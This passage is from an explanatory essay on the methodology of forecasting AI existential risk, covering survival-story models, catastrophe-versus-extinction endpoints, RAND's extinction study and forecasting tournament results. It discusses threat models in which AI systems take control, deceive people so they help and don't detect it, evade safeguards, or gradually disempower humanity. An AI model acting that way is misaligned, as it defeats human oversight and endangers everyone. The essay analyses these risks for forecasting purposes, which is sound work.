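| 90% / 10% | 50% | 82% | 89% | 18.25% |

In the last row, each story has a 50% chance of success overall, and someone who used that figure for every story would underestimate the probability of doom by a factor of nearly three.

Governments may also fail to ban powerful AI because alignment is going well and they see no need for a ban. Suppose alignment would work in half of all worlds, and governments ban powerful AI in 30% of those worlds and 70% of the others. The overall chance of a ban is still 50%, but if there is no ban, alignment now has only a 30% chance of failing. With the technical plateau and oversight each still at 50%, the chance of doom falls to 3.75%.

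Cappelen and colleagues describe another connection between oversight and a ban. In their scenario, a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because there is no disaster, nobody bans further development, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. They also say that the challenges to alignment and oversight overlap, because AI systems in conflict with people would be harder to control. This weakens their claim elsewhere that the challenges to each story are structurally independent.

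Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, adds that trying and failing to impose a ban could be worse than never trying. Research money might run out while AI systems continued to improve themselves, leaving people with outdated methods of oversight. Grossi thinks the four-story model doesn't really represent this effect. The formula can include it, because the chance that oversight fails without a ban is an average over worlds where governments tried to impose one and worlds where they didn't. But a forecaster who pictures only worlds where governments never tried will leave it out.

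Grossi also argues that the moderate optimist's 6.25% chance of doom is too low because aligned AI is itself a tool for oversight, which people lose if alignment fails. He therefore cuts the chance that oversight works from 50% to 25%, which raises the chance of doom to 9.4%. But Cappelen and colleagues define the original 50% as conditional on alignment failing, so it doesn't need this correction. Grossi's numbers are also inconsistent. He assumes that aligned AI always provides oversight, and alignment has a 50% chance of success, so aligned AI accounts for the entire 50% chance that oversight works. Oversight would then never work without alignment, and the chance of doom would be 12.5%.

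### Survival stories missing from the list

The product of the four failure probabilities equals the chance of doom only if the stories cover every way to survive. Dung (2025), in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, describes a future in which humanity survives because many superhuman AI systems keep one another from taking over, even though some or all of them are misaligned and some are completely outside human control. Even if the definition of oversight is broad enough to include such a future, Dung thinks forecasters will overestimate the chance of doom if they don't consider it when estimating the chance that oversight works.

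Dung concludes that survival stories give an upper bound on the risk, while arguments like Carlsmith's give a lower bound because they leave out some routes to catastrophe. He recommends using both. If the lower bound exceeds the upper bound, at least one of the estimates must be wrong. This check is useful only if both bounds describe the same event. Carlsmith's 5% covers permanent disempowerment by 2070, while Cappelen and colleagues consider thousands of years and don't count the loss of political control alone as doom. Carlsmith's figure is therefore not a lower bound on doom as they define it.

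Adding a category for "other survival stories" doesn't easily solve the problem. Grossi shows that a fifth story with a 50% chance of success would cut the moderate optimist's chance of doom from 6.25% to 3.1%. If the category contained four stories, each with a 50% chance, it would fall to 0.4%. Forecasters need to estimate the chance that something else saves humanity in the worlds where all four listed stories have failed.

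In their replies to critics, Cappelen and colleagues accept that their method gives an upper bound on the risk, but they doubt that the bound is far too high. They compare the method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the obvious reasons for staying away, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter. A short list works well for parties because people have seen many guests miss them. Nobody has similar experience of civilizations surviving powerful AI, so the analogy gives little reason to think the list of survival stories is nearly complete.

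### Gradual, accumulating risk

Even an upper bound is valid only if each story guarantees survival when it succeeds. Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, objects that the model assumes "decisive" risks, which are abrupt events such as a nuclear war started by people who control the weapons. Other risks accumulate. Before a financial crisis, for example, banks may reduce their reserves for years without obvious harm, until a shock they could once have survived brings down the system. Widespread use of AI in politics, the economy and the military could weaken society in the same way.

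A technical plateau would not prevent this kind of collapse, because no single AI system would have to be extremely powerful. A ban would also be less likely. Cappelen and colleagues hope accidents could persuade governments to impose one, but a society that is slowly becoming fragile may absorb every small shock until it is too late. Vredenburgh suggests developing ways to measure society's vulnerability, like the stress tests central banks use. She would also count it as an existential threat if competition with AI left people with extremely low well-being.

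Cappelen and colleagues reply that their long time horizon allows for gradual risks. If relatively weak AI systems caused extinction over hundreds of years, they would not call that a technical plateau, because the systems were powerful enough to destroy humanity. They acknowledge that their definition of doom leaves out very low well-being, but they doubt that AI systems competing for resources would reduce people to bare subsistence and stop short of extinction.

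Their definition keeps the first story consistent but makes a high probability for it harder to justify. A forecaster who gives it 90% must believe that scientific barriers will probably prevent AI from becoming capable of causing even a slow extinction. The later stories don't fit gradual risks well either. Cappelen and colleagues define alignment and oversight in terms of systems' goals, but society could become fragile even if no AI system has the goal of destroying it.

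If a technical plateau means only that no AI system becomes extremely powerful, forecasters have to add the risk that remains during a plateau. If that risk is 1%, it adds half a percentage point to the moderate optimist's 6.25% chance of doom. For the strong optimist, it adds 0.9 × 1% = 0.9 percentage points, which is 90 times the original estimate of 0.01%.

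## From catastrophe to extinction

Carlsmith's 5%, Adelstein's 2.6% and the moderate optimist's 6.25% all include futures in which people survive. To turn any of them into a probability of extinction, a forecaster has to estimate how likely it is that everyone dies if the catastrophe happens. *Extinction of the human species* points out that to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone, in every environment where people live, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce.

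### Extinction, collapse and disempowerment

Sienicki and Sienicki treat extinction as one of three endpoints. The other two are irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment. In irreversible collapse, humanity permanently loses the ability to keep or rebuild any viable civilization, even one unlike today's. In permanent disempowerment, people lose meaningful influence over civilization's direction and any realistic way to regain it, though they might still be numerous and prosperous.

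Great harm alone does not qualify as any of these outcomes. A disaster that kills billions isn't extinction if anyone survives, and a collapse lasting centuries isn't irreversible if recovery is still possible. Irreversible collapse is awkward to forecast because nobody in 2100 could observe that a loss is permanent. A forecaster could instead ask whether civilization will have recovered by 2200, but failing to recover by then would not make the collapse irreversible.

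Collapse and disempowerment can happen together or separately. The survivors of a collapse might still govern themselves, and disempowered people might live in a civilization that works well. Extinction overlaps with both because it ends human civilization and human influence. Sienicki and Sienicki assume extinction would also end humanity's long-term prospects. Someone who thinks the descendants of another species could carry on those prospects would need a different classification.

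Because of these overlaps, the chances of avoiding each endpoint can't simply be multiplied. Suppose the same dangerous AI process begins in 100 worlds, with these results:

| Outcome | Worlds |
|---|---|
| None of the three endpoints | 70 |
| Disempowerment only | 10 |
| Collapse only | 5 |
| Collapse and disempowerment, with survivors | 5 |
| Extinction, which brings the other two with it | 10 |

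Of 100 worlds, people avoid extinction in 90, collapse in 80 and disempowerment in 75. They avoid all three in 70, but multiplying 90%, 80% and 75% gives a 54% chance of doing so. This error raises the estimated risk of at least one of the three from 30% to 46%.

The error can also go the other way. An analyst could sort the 30 bad worlds into exclusive classes: 10 with extinction, 10 where people survive a collapse, and 10 with disempowerment only. The chance of avoiding each class is 90%, and multiplying the three chances gives 72.9%, slightly above the correct 70%. With exclusive classes, the analyst should add the three 10% risks instead.

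### The step missing from Carlsmith's chain

Carlsmith's fifth premise is that AI systems permanently disempower nearly all of humanity. To get a probability of extinction by this pathway, we need

P(premises 1 to 5) × P(extinction | premises 1 to 5).

His numbers give 5.4% for the first factor. The result is 0.5% if extinction follows 10% of the time and 2.7% if it follows 50% of the time.

This calculation skips the sixth premise, that disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, because people can die out whether or not anyone thinks disempowerment is bad in itself. A forecaster who keeps the premise has to estimate how likely extinction is given that disempowerment is a catastrophe. Suppose someone gives the premise 40%, the superforecasters' median in May 2023, and thinks extinction follows 20% of disempowerments. If extinction always counts as an existential catastrophe, it must follow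 half of the disempowerments that are catastrophes, since 20% / 40% = 50%. Multiplying 40% by 20% would put the chance of extinction after disempowerment at 8% instead of 20%.

The new step also needs its own date. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* argues that an AI system in control of the world would have no need to hurry, because it could carry out its plans over billions of years. Disempowerment by 2070 could therefore lead to extinction in 2300. A forecaster might reasonably assign a 50% probability to extinction at some point after disempowerment but only 10% to extinction by 2070.

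People sometimes compare forecasts without this step. In an article written with the Forecasting Research Institute, Hadshar lists Carlsmith's 5% beside forecasts that AI will reduce the human population below 5,000, and the product of his probabilities for the first four premises, about 14%, beside forecasts that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity. Hadshar notes that the definitions may differ, and here they differ a great deal. Disempowerment could leave everyone alive, and AI systems could do a trillion dollars of damage without killing anyone.

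### Endpoints reached without a catastrophe

Let C be a civilization-scale catastrophe involving AI, and let E be the event that humanity reaches at least one of the three endpoints. Sienicki and Sienicki divide the total risk into two branches:

P(E) = P(C) × P(E|C) + P(E and not C).

This is the identity from the first section, with a catastrophe as event A. Showing that the catastrophe caused the endpoint takes a separate argument.

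The branch without a catastrophe mainly covers gradual disempowerment. A government might let AI systems make more and more of its decisions because they make them faster and better. The officials who knew how to do the work would retire, and after some years nobody could take it over again without great disruption. Each transfer might be sensible, and people might keep the legal right to reverse it long after they had lost the ability. Sienicki and Sienicki count this as an endpoint only if the loss of control is permanent. People often delegate decisions without losing the power to change the arrangement.

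Suppose there is a 20% chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe, which leads to an endpoint 10% of the time. If there is no catastrophe, there is a 2% chance of permanent disempowerment. The total is

0.20 × 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.02 = 3.6%.

An analyst who considered only catastrophes would get 2% and miss nearly half the risk.

The branch without a catastrophe adds nothing to the probability of literal extinction if the definition of C includes every way that everyone could die before the deadline. A common definition of catastrophe is the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. If losses never exceeded 10% in a five-year period, the population after 75 years would be at least 0.9¹⁵, or 21%, of its original size, which is about 1.7 billion people. Extinction by 2100 therefore requires a catastrophe of this kind, and the formula reduces to P(C) × P(extinction|C), provided that C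 includes every such catastrophe that leads to an extinction the forecaster attributes to AI.

Over a longer period, the extra branch matters again. A population that shrank by 10% every five years would take about 680 years to fall below 5,000, so humanity could die out slowly without any five-year period counting as a catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues, who consider thousands of years, would need to include this possibility.

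### Slow damage before a sudden collapse

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones, as Vredenburgh does. Accumulative risks build up until a modest shock causes society to collapse. For example, Kasirzadeh imagines a world in 2040 where AI-generated propaganda has made public debate nearly impossible, criminals break into networks of household devices, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025.

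This distinction differs from the one between endpoints with and without a catastrophe. Kasirzadeh's accumulative pathway ends in a collapse, so it belongs on the catastrophe branch even though the damage builds slowly. Gradual disempowerment might never involve a collapse.

Fragility is a shared cause because it makes a catastrophe more likely and recovery from it less likely. Suppose there is a 25% chance that society becomes fragile.

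| | Fragile society | Resilient society |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a catastrophe | 40% | 10% |
| Chance that a catastrophe leads to an endpoint | 30% | 2% |

The probability of a catastrophe that leads to an endpoint is

0.25 × 0.40 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 0.10 × 0.02 = 3.15%.

A forecaster who averaged each row separately would get a 17.5% chance of catastrophe and a 9% chance that a catastrophe leads to an endpoint. Multiplying these gives 1.6%, half the correct answer. The conditional probability should be 18%, because more than half of the catastrophes happen in fragile societies.

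This also limits what we can infer from past recoveries. A society that recovered from a war or plague may have been much more resilient than one that has spent decades becoming dependent on unreliable AI systems.

### When a safeguard makes the remaining catastrophes worse

Sienicki and Sienicki warn that a safeguard can reduce the total risk but make recovery from the remaining catastrophes less likely on average, if it mostly prevents catastrophes from which people would have recovered. For example, automatic limits on AI systems might stop most accidents but few deliberate attempts to evade control. The table shows the effect in 1,000 possible worlds, leaving out endpoints reached without a catastrophe.

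| | Before the safeguard | After the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Worlds with a recoverable catastrophe | 180 | 35 |
| Worlds where a catastrophe leads to an endpoint | 20 | 15 |
| P(C) | 20% | 5% |
| P(E\|C) | 10% | 30% |
| P(C) × P(E\|C) | 2% | 1.5% |

The safeguard prevents 145 recoverable catastrophes and 5 of the worst ones, which reduces the risk of reaching an endpoint through a catastrophe by one quarter. P(C) falls by three quarters and P(E|C) triples, so tracking only one of them would give a misleading picture of how the danger changed.

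A lower P(E|C) can likewise accompany a higher risk of extinction. If a new technology raised the chance of a catastrophe from 20% to 40%, but most of the additional catastrophes were recoverable, P(E|C) might fall from 10% to 6%. The risk of extinction, which is the product of the two probabilities, would still rise from 2% to 2.4%.

Some measures also lower the risk on one branch but raise it on the other. Suppose governments give AI systems control of emergency services, which cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 20% to 10% and leaves P(E|C) at 10%. The risk through catastrophes falls from 2% to 1%. If relying on AI in this way also raises the chance of permanent disempowerment without a catastrophe from 1% to 2.5%, the total risk rises from 3% to 3.5%.

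Neither P(C) nor P(E|C) can therefore measure progress by itself. A fall in P(E|C) lowers the risk of extinction if everything else stays the same, as it might if people stored food and backup equipment that made recovery easier but didn't prevent a catastrophe. If other probabilities change too, analysts have to recalculate the whole sum.

### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

In 2025 researchers at RAND, a policy research organization, published a study of how AI could cause human extinction. They asked only whether an AI system could kill everyone, not whether it would try. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* how he worked with an engineer and a mathematician. They started with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to disprove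 it.

RAND researchers examined nuclear war, engineered pandemics and deliberate heating of the planet. The conclusions in the table come from passages of their report quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), and most of the obstacles come from Vermeer's article.

| Scenario | Main obstacle to extinction | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | The world's 12,000 or so warheads are too few to reach everyone or to irradiate all usable farmland | No plausible way for AI to cause extinction |
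| Engineered pandemics | Some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI system would have to reach them | The researchers couldn't rule it out |
| Deliberate global heating | The AI system would have to arrange the production of huge quantities of powerful greenhouse gases without anyone stopping it | A true extinction threat, though AI's part in it is unclear |

The pandemic scenario shows that even an enormous catastrophe can fall far short of extinction. Vermeer calculates that a disease killing 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and he thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. For fewer than 5,000 people to remain, no more than about 1 in 1.6 million could survive.

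The RAND researchers concluded that an AI system would need four things to cause extinction:

- the objective of causing it
- control over key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade or deceive people so that they help it and don't discover what it is doing
- the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it

Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build a system with all four, perhaps by accident. The study doesn't estimate how likely this is. Any estimate should account for the four probably being correlated, since a system able to run factories without people would probably also be good at deceiving them. If each has a 30% chance and they are independent, the chance of all four is about 0.8%. If the first has a 30% chance and each of the others has an 80% chance given those before it, the chance of all four is about 15%.

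The list is more convincing as a set of requirements for a secret attack than for extinction in general. The Existential Risk Observatory's reply describes an AI system that has already taken control and can order some people to kill the rest. Such a system wouldn't need to hide. Carlsmith's fifth premise ends in this situation, so we can't use RAND's doubts about a secret attack to estimate how likely extinction is after disempowerment.

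An AI system might also kill everyone without intending to. RAND's researchers thought extinction was implausible in their three scenarios unless someone intended it. But participants in a forecasting tournament described by Hadshar suggested that AI systems might use up resources people need, cool the planet for their own purposes, or fight one another with humans caught in between. RAND's scenarios don't include these possibilities, so the four requirements don't apply to every path to extinction.

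Extinction could also result from a combination of disasters. The RAND report gives the example of a pathogen too weak to kill everyone, combined with nuclear strikes on the places where survivors live. It adds that a small surviving population would be much more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe. An analyst who estimated only the chance that at least one method kills everyone on its own would miss these combinations.

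### Forecasts of catastrophe and extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 and published the results in 2023. In it, 169 superforecasters and experts worked in teams and tried to persuade one another. They gave one probability that AI would cause a catastrophe, meaning the death of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, and another that it would cause extinction. The institute counted a population below 5,000 as extinction, so the extinction forecasts include some futures with survivors.

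Hadshar reports the medians for superforecasters and for about 30 AI experts. The table adds the ratio of each pair of medians.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters: AI catastrophe | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Superforecasters: AI extinction | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Ratio | 1% | 4% | 18% |
| AI experts: AI catastrophe | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI experts: AI extinction | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
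| Ratio | 6% | 22% | 25% |

Both groups thought extinction much less likely than catastrophe. Some participants doubted that an AI system would bother to hunt down millions of people in remote places. Others replied that it might have many ways to kill everyone and would need only one to work. The blog Astral Codex Ten suggests that forecasters who expected survivors may have imagined people winning a war against AI, terrorists using AI to make a weapon, or an AI system taking over and letting people live.

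The step from catastrophe to extinction can change which risk looks worse. The superforecasters' median probability for a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was 4%, nearly twice their median for an AI catastrophe. But their median for extinction from nuclear weapons was 0.074%, a fifth of their median for extinction from AI.

The ratios in the table are not the groups' conditional probabilities of extinction given catastrophe. Medians don't divide correctly, for the same reason that they don't multiply correctly. Here is an example with three forecasters:

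| | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction given catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 1% | 0.5% | 50% |
| Second forecaster | 2% | 0.02% | 1% |
| Third forecaster | 30% | 15% | 50% |
| Median | 2% | 0.5% | 50% |

Dividing the median for extinction by the median for catastrophe gives 25%, which none of the three forecasters believes. As with Carlsmith's reviewers, dividing the averages gives the group's conditional probability, which here is 47% (5.2% divided by 11%). Calculating this probability for the tournament would require the individual forecasts.

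After the tournament, the institute asked some of the participants how likely extinction would be if AGI arrived by 2070. Among the 78 superforecasters who answered, this assumption raised the median probability of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%. *Astral Codex Ten* quotes a comparison of the 1% with 0.38%, the median for all the superforecasters, which understates the increase because the groups differ. Extending the deadline for extinction to 2200 raised the superforecasters' median from 1% to 3%, but the experts' only from 6% to 7%.

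These forecasts predate ChatGPT, and newer surveys don't fully replace them. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a follow-up from 2023, 11 people worried about AI put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and 11 skeptics put it at 0.12%. Like Carlsmith's 5%, these estimates leave out the step from existential catastrophe to extinction.

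Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) summarizes the most recent results, from a survey held in May and June 2026 that used the same 10% threshold for a catastrophe. The median expert gave an AI catastrophe by 2100 a 2% chance if AI progress is slow, with AI still an assistant to human workers in 2030. The median forecast was 10% if AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030.

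The institute calculated ratios more carefully this time. It divided each person's two answers to get AI's share of the risk of catastrophe from all causes, then took the median. The experts' median share was 67% with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress.

The published summary gives no forecast of extinction. Multiplying the new 10% by the experts' 2022 ratio of 25% would not give a sound estimate (the result is 2.5%), because it would combine answers from different groups, treat a ratio of medians as a conditional probability, and assume that rapid progress makes catastrophes more common but no harder to survive.
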